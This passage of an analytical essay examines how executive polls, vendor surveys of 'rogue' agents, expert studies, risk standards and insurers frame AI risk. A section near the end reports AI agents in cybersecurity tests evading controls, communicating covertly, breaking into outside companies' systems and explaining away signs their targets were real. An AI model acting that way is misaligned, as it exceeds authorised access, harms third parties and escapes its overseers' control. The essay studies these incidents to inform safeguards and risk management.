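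The wording made it easy to agree, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say that AI has the potential to cause it. Gizmodo then turned the answer into a prediction with the headline *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity*. The three reported answers add up to 100%, so a chief executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 30 years apparently had to choose between a date that was too early and "never".

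The poll is now mainly of historical interest, because it was taken when ChatGPT was about six months old and few companies had given AI agents access to their systems.

### Next year or the next decade

For the 2026 edition of its Risk Barometer, the insurer Allianz (2026) asked 3,338 risk managers in 97 countries and territories which corporate concerns would matter most in the year ahead. AI came second, behind cyber incidents. Allianz reports that 32% voted for AI and that its rise from tenth place was the biggest jump in the ranking.

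A change of label may explain part of the jump. In 2025 Allianz called the category "New technologies" and mentioned AI only as an example, and people can more easily vote for a worry that is listed by name. Allianz's examples for the new category include implementation challenges, liability and misinformation. A risk manager who feared human extinction could have chosen it, but the results wouldn't distinguish that vote from one about a failed software project. The one-year horizon also discourages such a vote, since few people expect extinction within a year.

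Allianz also asked about extreme events over five years, which it called "black swans". The scenario that respondents found most plausible, chosen by 51%, was a geopolitical conflict that paralyses global supply chains. Risk managers who worry about AI don't necessarily oppose it. Allianz found that close to half thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and a fifth thought the opposite.

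For *The Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 global risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The same people rated the same risks for both periods, so the difference in rank comes from the time horizon alone.

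AI also came eighth when respondents picked a risk for the current year, though the World Economic Forum reports that only 4% chose it. With votes spread over many risks, about 50 worried respondents can put AI in the top ten for 2026. It can still rank 30th by severity for a period that includes 2026, because that ranking depends on what all 1,300 respondents think of it.

The entry on AI covers both mass unemployment and extinction, so its fifth place doesn't show which of them respondents had in mind. The panel also includes leaders from outside business, so the ranking doesn't reflect the views of executives alone. Brewer and Handley mention these "other leaders" in *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business*, but the headline does not.

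### KPMG's account of its clients

In November 2026, Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG's US firm, said that executives' boardroom conversations are now mostly about business transformation and cyber risks, and that their fears about the workforce are fading (Revell, 2026, *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats*). He mentioned two projects related to cybersecurity, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

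Walsh probably hears things that chief executives would not write on a questionnaire. But a consultant's recollections of conversations are not based on a fixed question or a count of answers, and the executives are clients or potential clients of KPMG. The firm sells advice on both transformation and cybersecurity, so its own partners may have raised these subjects. It has also published a joint report on malicious bots with Cequence Security, which sponsored one of the surveys on rogue agents.

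Walsh's account may well be accurate about what boards discuss, since it agrees with Allianz's ranking, in which cyber incidents came first. It is less informative about jobs, because boards can talk less about jobs without job cuts becoming any less likely.

### Two surveys of rogue agents

Cawley (2026), in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, introduces the news with "Don't say Skynet", a reference to the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The survey it reports was about breaches of company policy. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), The Harris Poll conducted the survey for Dataiku, which sells AI software to companies.

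Earlier that September, Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, had reported on a survey by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, for Cequence Security. The two surveys differ in nearly every respect:

| | Dataiku's survey | Cequence's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | The Harris Poll | EMA |
| Who answered | 685 CIOs in eight countries | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that use AI agents or are evaluating them |
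| What counted | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, even if the company caught it in time |
| Result in the headline | 53% in the UK | 65% |
| What the sponsor sells | Software for running and controlling agents | Security for applications and agents |

Neither definition requires anything like a rebellion. An agent that refunded a customer too much would meet Dataiku's definition, and one that tried to open a forbidden file would meet EMA's, even if the company's controls stopped it.

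The 65% in EMA's survey combines two answers. TechInformed reports that 29% of respondents chose "measurable organizational impact", with examples such as data exposure or financial loss, and 36% chose a near miss caught before it did material harm. That is about 59 organisations with some damage and 72 with no material harm. EMA didn't break the damage down by type or severity, so the 59 could include both trivial and severe incidents.

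The 29% and the 36% must both be shares of the whole sample, because they add up to the 65% of companies affected. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead gives the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would make it only 19% of the whole sample.

Without the near misses, EMA's figure is 29%, close to the 31% of CIOs across all eight countries who reported an incident to Dataiku. This could be a coincidence, since the samples and definitions differ. Still, "about three in ten" is a better summary of the two surveys than either headline, at least for the kinds of companies that took part.

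The British figure is less certain than it looks. The News International's report on the survey doesn't say how many of the 685 CIOs were British. An equal split between the countries would give about 86, and an earlier survey by Dataiku and The Harris Poll included 75 British CIOs out of 600, according to IT Brief UK. With 86 random respondents, the margin of error would be nearly 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could easily be below half. The gap between 53% and 31% is probably too large to be due to chance, but British CIOs may just be more willing to call something a breach of policy.

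A few weeks earlier, Jitterbit's *Running Fast to Get to the Middle* (2026) had instead described British companies as conservative, with almost no project risk, and added that many of them use Jitterbit, which sells automation software. Dataiku's earlier research fits its rogue-agent figure better. Greenberg's *UK Data Leaders ‘Most Optimistic’ About AI* reported that British data leaders were the least likely in the world to have delayed or blocked an agent. Perhaps they deployed more agents and therefore had more trouble. Or perhaps Jitterbit and Dataiku asked about different things, since a project can succeed commercially even if an agent breaks a rule.

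### What a sponsor can influence

A sponsor can shape a survey without faking answers, by choosing what to ask about, how broadly to define an incident and which number to put at the top of the press release. A company that sells controls for agents has much more reason to pay for a survey about misbehaving agents than for one on whether the misbehaviour costs more than the controls.

Both September surveys led to advice that suits their sponsors. EMA recommended governing agents' actions in real time, and Cequence Security promises in *New Cequence & EMA Research* that its platform will secure, govern and control agents and protect against "rogue agents". Florian Douetteau, Dataiku's chief executive, distinguished watching an agent from deciding whether it should keep running, and said most companies can't make that decision with their current set-up. techtouchasia's *Dataiku* (2025) covers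 Agent Hub, one of the company's products for this purpose.

The choice of respondents raises EMA's figure too. EMA left out companies with no interest in agents, which would have had no rogue agents to report. This was sensible for a study of how companies manage agents, but it means that "65% of enterprises" is 65% of fairly large organisations that already have agents or are considering them. Nine in ten respondents worked in technology roles, and 71% were at organisations headquartered in North America.

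Sponsored surveys can also understate a problem. A company that keeps poor records of its agents' actions may not know about an incident, and a CIO may not want to admit one, even anonymously. The headline rates could therefore leave out some serious incidents and still be inflated by minor ones.

Similar surveys have produced much higher numbers. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports a figure from ServiceNow, which sells business software. The software company Gravitee also found 88% when it polled 750 technology executives in Britain and the United States, but DIGIT explains that this includes companies that only suspected a breach. In November, DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covered a new Gravitee survey, in which the figure was about half. A different question or group of respondents seems a likelier reason for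 the drop than agents becoming much safer. Managers who see 31%, 53%, 65% and 88% in the trade press can learn mainly that vendors define incidents differently.

### When experts can answer "catastrophic"

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, put a different question to 272 experts in AI risk from 37 countries. The survey ran between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

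The researchers gave the experts a fixed list of 24 risks, from discrimination to AI misalignment. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

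| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% |
| Competition between AI developers | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures, the first two risks fell to 12%. AI misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%, and no risk fell below 5%.

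These figures estimate the chance of catastrophe, not extinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* described the study's finding in July as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths would also count. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Many of the catastrophes in the study would therefore be large but recoverable. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

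The answer format may also have raised the numbers. People who divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in every box, which might help explain why every risk kept at least 5% even with safety measures. An even split would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages in the study. The averages also don't show how sharply the experts disagreed, especially about the probability of catastrophe. Vasco Grilo commented on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), an online summary by one of the researchers, and asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered the same harms from all causes. The study has no such baseline, so it can't show how much of the danger comes from AI.

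The panel was probably more worried about AI than specialists in general because of how its members were recruited. The researchers approached people from a database, asked participants to suggest colleagues and let experts nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or at a colleague's suggestion, 163 completed the survey. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its risks and to spend time on such a survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

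The study also had a corporate sponsor, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but, according to the researchers, had no influence on the data or the analysis. The bank has less to gain from a high number than a company that sells controls for agents, though it might welcome the finding that AI developers and governments bear most of the responsibility. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists practitioners from financial services and other large companies among its experts, so comparing the experts with executives isn't simply comparing academics with managers.

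The experts and the executives agree more than their headline numbers suggest. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, when every expert was asked to name three top concerns, and cyber incidents led Allianz's ranking. False information is among the experts' five most severe risks and ranked second in the World Economic Forum's two-year outlook. But a risk manager who votes for "cyber incidents" may be thinking of a week without a booking system, while the experts were estimating the chance of a national or global disaster.

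### One manager, several answers

A manager could answer these surveys very differently without changing their mind. They might be almost certain that a hacker will use AI to steal company data next year, and put the chance that AI ends civilisation by 2050 at 2%. Allianz would record a worry about cyber incidents. The Yale poll could count the manager among the 42%, because a 2% chance is still potential and some of it falls within ten years. The manager might report a near miss in EMA's survey, and would probably put a few points on catastrophe in the MIT study.

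A survey's list of answers can also exclude existential risk. Fortune (2026) reported in February that 61% of organisations called AI their top data security risk in a survey by Thales, which sells data protection. Respondents who feared superintelligence could express that fear only as a concern about data. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* has a threatening title, but the 900 chief executives surveyed feared losing their jobs if their AI projects failed.

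Asking directly about loss of control doesn't by itself separate everyday harms from existential danger. *Brits fear AI is slipping out of human control* (Koopman, 2026) reports that more than eight in ten Britons polled in August 2026 were worried AI could act outside the limits set by humans. That description could apply to an invoicing agent that exceeds its spending cap or to a system that takes over the internet.

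A more informative survey would first ask randomly selected executives to describe in their own words the worst harm they expect from AI, before showing them any list. It would then ask them to estimate the chance, within one year and within ten, of specific outcomes such as a costly data leak at their company, a million deaths or human extinction. Every respondent would give separate estimates for everyday and existential risks, instead of a vote for "AI" that could refer to either.

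## What companies do about AI risk

A large company usually acts on a risk only after someone has entered it in the risk register, whatever its executives tell pollsters they fear. AI risks go through the same process as fire or fraud, and that process favours some dangers over others even before articles about them have any influence.

### From the register to the boardroom

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The manager writes down what could go wrong, for example that fraudsters talk the agent into paying them, and estimates how likely this is and what it would cost. That manager normally becomes the risk's owner. The owner chooses controls, such as requiring a person to approve any refund over $200, and estimates the risk again with them in place. If the remaining risk is still more than the company will accept, the project needs more controls or a different plan.

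A central risk team compares the entries from every department and reports the largest to the board, perhaps once a quarter. Internal auditors later test the controls, and in this case they might ask the agent for a $500 refund. An entry for extinction would have no owner and no control to test, so it would probably never reach the board.

Companies mostly give responsibility for AI to departments that already deal with everyday hazards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, includes a survey of business leaders that the institute ran with McKinsey. Information security had the main responsibility for AI governance at 21% of their organisations, risk and compliance at 19%, and a dedicated AI role at 17%, while 5% had no department responsible for it. A security team will tend to see AI as a matter of access and leaks, because it knows how to handle those.

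### What the main standards require

The best-known American guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. Companies adopt it voluntarily. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible.
- **Map:** work out where a system will run and whom it could affect.
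- **Measure:** test it for reliability, safety, bias and similar qualities.
- **Manage:** rank the risks, act on the worst and be ready to switch the system off.

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in the same year. It covers similar ground, but outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. The company has to write an AI policy, assign roles, assess and address its risks, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.

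Both documents cover everyday loss of control. Stanford HAI cites both as references for safety and gives the example of an industrial control system that returns to manual operation when readings go out of range. NIST also advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system if it presents catastrophic risks that they can't yet manage. This is firmer than the advice in most business articles, but NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and its framework has no test for recognising a catastrophic risk.

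A company could also include a catastrophe in its ISO assessment of effects on society, but neither document requires it to consider human extinction. An ISO certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risk, but little evidence of how severe a scenario the company considered.

A risk manager could also start from one of the many published lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had collected 65 such lists by March 2025 and sorted their 1,612 risks into 24 categories. The Maastricht researchers used this MIT scheme to code annual reports. The table shows how many of the 65 lists include each of several categories.

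| Category | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% |
| Privacy leaks | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| Unreliable AI | 56% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% |
| Several AI systems interacting | 5% |

Nearly half of the documents (48%) cover AI that pursues its own goals, so a lack of lists that include this risk can't be why companies leave it out of their annual reports. But that figure overstates the attention to existential danger, since the category also includes programs that merely cheat on their tasks. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 categories, and the fullest covers 19, so a manager who relies on a single list will probably miss most of the categories. The lists come largely from research literature, and a company's own risk register may look quite different.

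### An invented company with two risks

In a made-up example, a company worth $10 billion faces a 20% chance each year of a data leak that would cost it $50 million, and a 0.1% chance of an event that ends civilisation. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so the second event would cost it $10 billion. The expected loss, which is probability multiplied by cost, is $10 million a year for each.

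| | Data leak | End of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 20% | 0.1% |
| Loss to the company | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Effect of the company's controls | Halve the chance | Cut the chance by a thousandth |
| Expected loss avoided per year | $5 million | $10,000 |

If each set of controls costs $1 million a year, the company should pay for the controls against the leak and not the ones against extinction, because the money does the company 500 times as much good there. It can reach this conclusion without thinking that extinction is unlikely or unimportant.

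Suppose the directors read a persuasive article and raise their estimate of the second risk tenfold, to 1% a year. Its expected loss becomes $100 million, ten times that of the leak, but the same controls would avoid only $100,000 of it. The two sets of controls would be equally worthwhile only if the directors put the chance of the end of civilisation at 50% a year. So articles that argue about the probability may not change what this company buys.

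Many companies use a cruder method: they score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two. The leak might get 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, for a score of 12. The end of civilisation would get 1 and 5, for a score of 5. A five-point scale can't show that one loss is 200 times the other, so the end of civilisation ranks below the leak even though their expected losses are equal.

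The result depends most on leaving out the harm to everyone else. The second event would kill about 8 billion people. If the company valued each life at $1 million, less than government safety rules typically use, cutting the chance by the same amount would be worth $8 billion a year. But directors answer to shareholders, and no accounting rule requires them to count strangers' deaths as a cost.

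Liability law leads companies to count some harm to strangers in their risk registers, because victims can sue, but only up to the value of the company. If the AI agent of a company worth $10 billion could cause $100 billion of damage to others, the directors would still enter a loss of $10 billion, and the victims or the public would bear the rest. The register can therefore understate harms far smaller than human extinction.

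An article could still change the company's decision if it changed one of the other assumptions, for instance by showing that large customers have more influence over AI laboratories than the company thought.

### Which safeguards companies report

In the Stanford and McKinsey survey, business leaders said which of 15 AI risks were relevant to their organisation and which ones it was actively reducing. These are some of the answers for 2025:

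| Risk | Relevant | Actively reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Job losses | 16% | 11% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Of the 15 risks on the survey's list, autonomous or unintended action is the closest to loss of control. It also has the widest gap between concern and action, at 15 percentage points. It was new to the survey and perhaps to many companies. The list has no entry for catastrophe, and the risks that affect society more than the company are near the bottom, as we would expect from the invented example.

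The share of organisations with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. But having a policy is a minimal standard, and organisations averaged only 2.3 on McKinsey's four-point scale of maturity, where 3 means that all the necessary practices are in place.

In the survey reported by Stanford HAI, only 8% said they had experienced an AI incident, the same as a year earlier. The 65% in the survey for Cequence Security includes near misses, whereas Stanford HAI counts injuries, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of people's rights and damage to property or the environment, which helps explain the gap. Half of the affected organisations in the Stanford HAI survey had three to five incidents, up from 30%. However, nearly 500 people answered that survey, according to the bank MUFG (2026), so the affected group is only about 40 organisations, and a change of that size could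 easily be noise.

McKinsey's latest general survey is larger but less detailed about safeguards. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. The "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of their operating profit, were much more likely than others to be working to reduce the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions.

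McKinsey's consultants present risk management as one of the practices that set high performers apart, but the survey can't show whether the controls helped these companies succeed. There were only 92 high performers, and they were more than three times as likely to be scaling agents in most departments, so they had more agents to control.

McKinsey, Deloitte and the other firms behind most of these figures sell related advice, and they rely on what companies say about themselves. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders directly involved in their organisation's AI programme, and even among them, few called their organisation's governance of agents mature. The AI Incident Database is an independent source whose human editors check each case. It added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233. But it counts only reported harms and near misses, so its count can rise because people use AI more or because journalists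 take more interest. It also can't show which companies had controls.

### What insurers exclude

Insurers lose money when they misjudge AI risk. For years, most of their policies didn't mention AI, so ordinary liability or cyber insurance covered losses from it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers had to pay for computer break-ins that they had not factored into their premiums.

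In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower one applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

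The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional advisers and trustees. It excludes claims over almost any use or development of AI, including a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. It also excludes claims over the company's own AI policies and procedures, so directors accused of governing AI badly might have to pay for their own defence.

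Lawyers will probably argue for years about what the exclusions cover. The standard forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes a whole production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. But a camera that only accepts or rejects parts may not be generative AI under this definition, unless a court counts those decisions as responses.

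Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain such wording. In July the lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, but that it was too early to say what each would do. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. By November, Erin Kenneally was saying that insurers were removing AI from policies faster than they were adding it, and that many companies had lost cover without realising (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, so she benefits if the market is in trouble. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has different interests, and he worries that broad exclusions would cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini,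 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

A company whose liability policy excludes AI may still have other cover. The law firm Jones Day (2026) argues that if an AI failure halts a logistics company's deliveries, its cyber or property policy may pay. Some insurers also sell policies for AI that gives false answers or performs badly. None of these arrangements separates everyday risk from existential risk. Insurers exclude AI whatever the size of the harm, and they worry most about many claims at once, the problem that Anthropic raised with its investors.

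### Agents that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked into Hugging Face. They got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had found a way to leave one another messages and share what they learned. No human had told them to attack another company. Only 5% of the classifications in the MIT repository cover several AI systems interacting, so few would have prepared a risk manager for this.

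Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew where the attack came from. Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed. The models did not need to break out of the test environment, which was supposed to be sealed, because somebody had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told that it was not connected.

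Some experts object to calling any of this rogue. "It's not gone rogue," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says of OpenAI's agent in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thinks it did what it was asked and cheated. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that the word hides managers' decisions and could give the company a defence in the official inquiries, including those by a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission.

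They have a point, since OpenAI chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards. But a manager's bad decision doesn't make the model's behaviour acceptable. In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models. They seemed to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

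Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) says that fear of rogue agents was leading companies to limit what agents can do and which systems they can reach, and to set rules for when humans must step in. Its main figures come from a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents performed simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

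Those figures show that companies are cautious, but not that they were reacting to the incidents. Infosys and HfS published them "earlier this year", possibly before July. The other evidence in the article is mostly comment from executives at technology suppliers. McKinsey's survey can't show a reaction either, because it closed on 8 June, six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. To show that companies cut their agents' autonomy in response, researchers would need to survey the same companies, or preferably inspect the same agents' permissions, before and after the incidents.

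The AI labs' own response is much better documented, though the information comes from the labs themselves. Anthropic paused some of its tests and training, and added a monitor that can block an agent trying to leave its test environment. It also asked outside testers to follow new rules, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed. OpenAI delayed some training and tightened its models' access to the internet.

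### What makes companies change

Regulators, incidents, insurers, customers and commentators put pressure on companies, often in the same months, so it's hard to tell which one led a company to change a given practice.

The clearest evidence is that incidents change what companies do, at least at AI laboratories. OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents of its own the next. Anthropic named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason, and no regulator or insurer could have forced such a change in two days. Anthropic learned about the problem by reading, but it read a rival's factual account of a failure in nearly identical tests, which is very different from an article that tells managers to govern their agents. A retailer that reads about the same incident has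 much less reason to think its own systems are at risk.

The summer's incidents can't explain everything, because the share of organisations without a responsible AI policy had already halved by the time of the Stanford and McKinsey survey, which began in December 2025. Regulation is a likelier cause. In that survey, 60% said the EU's data protection law had influenced their practices, 43% named the EU's AI Act, 36% ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% NIST's framework. Only 12% named no law or standard. But respondents chose from a list of laws and standards, so they couldn't say that an incident, an insurer or a magazine had influenced them more. The high figure for data protection suggests that some of what companies call responsible AI is privacy work they would have to do anyway.

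Insurers could change what companies do by refusing to cover those with weak controls, or by leaving companies to bear their own losses. They may be starting to do so. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, found insurers reviewing whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker under existing policy wording. But if Kenneally is right that many companies don't know exclusions have removed their cover, those exclusions can't have made those companies more careful.

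There is a similar lack of evidence about customers. IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, says investment in governance is increasingly a requirement for entering a market, citing 17% growth in AI governance roles in a year. Stanford HAI's summary gives that figure, but its chart instead shows that the share of organisations where such a role has the main responsibility rose from 14% to 17%. In any case, growth in these roles doesn't show that customers demanded them.

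Business commentary mostly followed events in 2026. TechTarget's advice on limiting agents' autonomy, for example, appeared five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Such articles may influence how a company responds more than whether it responds. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* urges companies to adopt NIST's framework because so many of them now tell investors about AI risks. A worried company that takes this advice is using the article's remedy to respond to pressure from investors or the law. A survey would probably record only that NIST had influenced the company.

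Researchers could separate these causes with better-designed studies. To test the effect of commentary, a trade association could send a briefing on AI agents to a random half of its members and, six months later, compare the permissions each half gives its agents. To test the effect of insurers, researchers could use policy renewal dates, which companies usually fixed long before anyone worried about AI. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion to policies that renew from 1 January, companies that renew in January and those that renew in June will have read the same news by spring, but only the first group will have lost cover.

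Studying the effect of regulation would require comparing similar companies that are and aren't covered by a new law. Incidents are the hardest to study because everyone hears about them at once, though companies that use the affected laboratory's models might react more strongly than those that use a competitor's.

The experiment by Cuéllar and colleagues comes close to this. Managers were randomly assigned to read about AI regulation, and those who did became less inclined to adopt AI. But the experiment measured what managers intended, not which controls they installed. It is unclear whether anyone has used the stronger designs to study AI safeguards. Until such results are available, the claim that business commentary changes how companies handle AI risk is a plausible guess.

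### Whether everyday controls help against extreme risk

The incidents provide some evidence that ordinary precautions help guard against more than everyday harm. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, and that checking the internet connection beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. It also says that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. At OpenAI, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led to the discovery. A much more capable agent would still need access to other systems to do great harm, and every barrier gives people another chance to notice it.

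The same incidents show how controls can give false reassurance. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't grasp what this meant. They closed a known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. A risk register that week would probably have shown the problem as fixed, but within days the agents had found another way out.

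Better security may also not be enough. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) cites researchers who say that improved controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents. Kenneally goes further, claiming that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. That number is less alarming if the incidents include false answers or copyright disputes, which such controls can't prevent.

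Companies that depend on the same few AI models share a risk that their separate risk registers can't show. Each company may reasonably judge that its own agent is unlikely to fail badly, but if an update makes the model behave dangerously everywhere, thousands of agents could fail on the same day. A hard limit on payments would still hold because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but a control that uses one copy of the model to supervise another might fail too.

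The everyday controls seem well worth having, and they probably make medium-sized disasters less likely while agents remain about as capable as they are now. But a good record with today's agents can give companies false assurance about much more capable ones. Companies can partly guard against this by testing controls on an agent that is trying to defeat them. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to have a model attempt to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin. Few retailers could run such a test themselves, so most depend on the laboratory that supplies their model.
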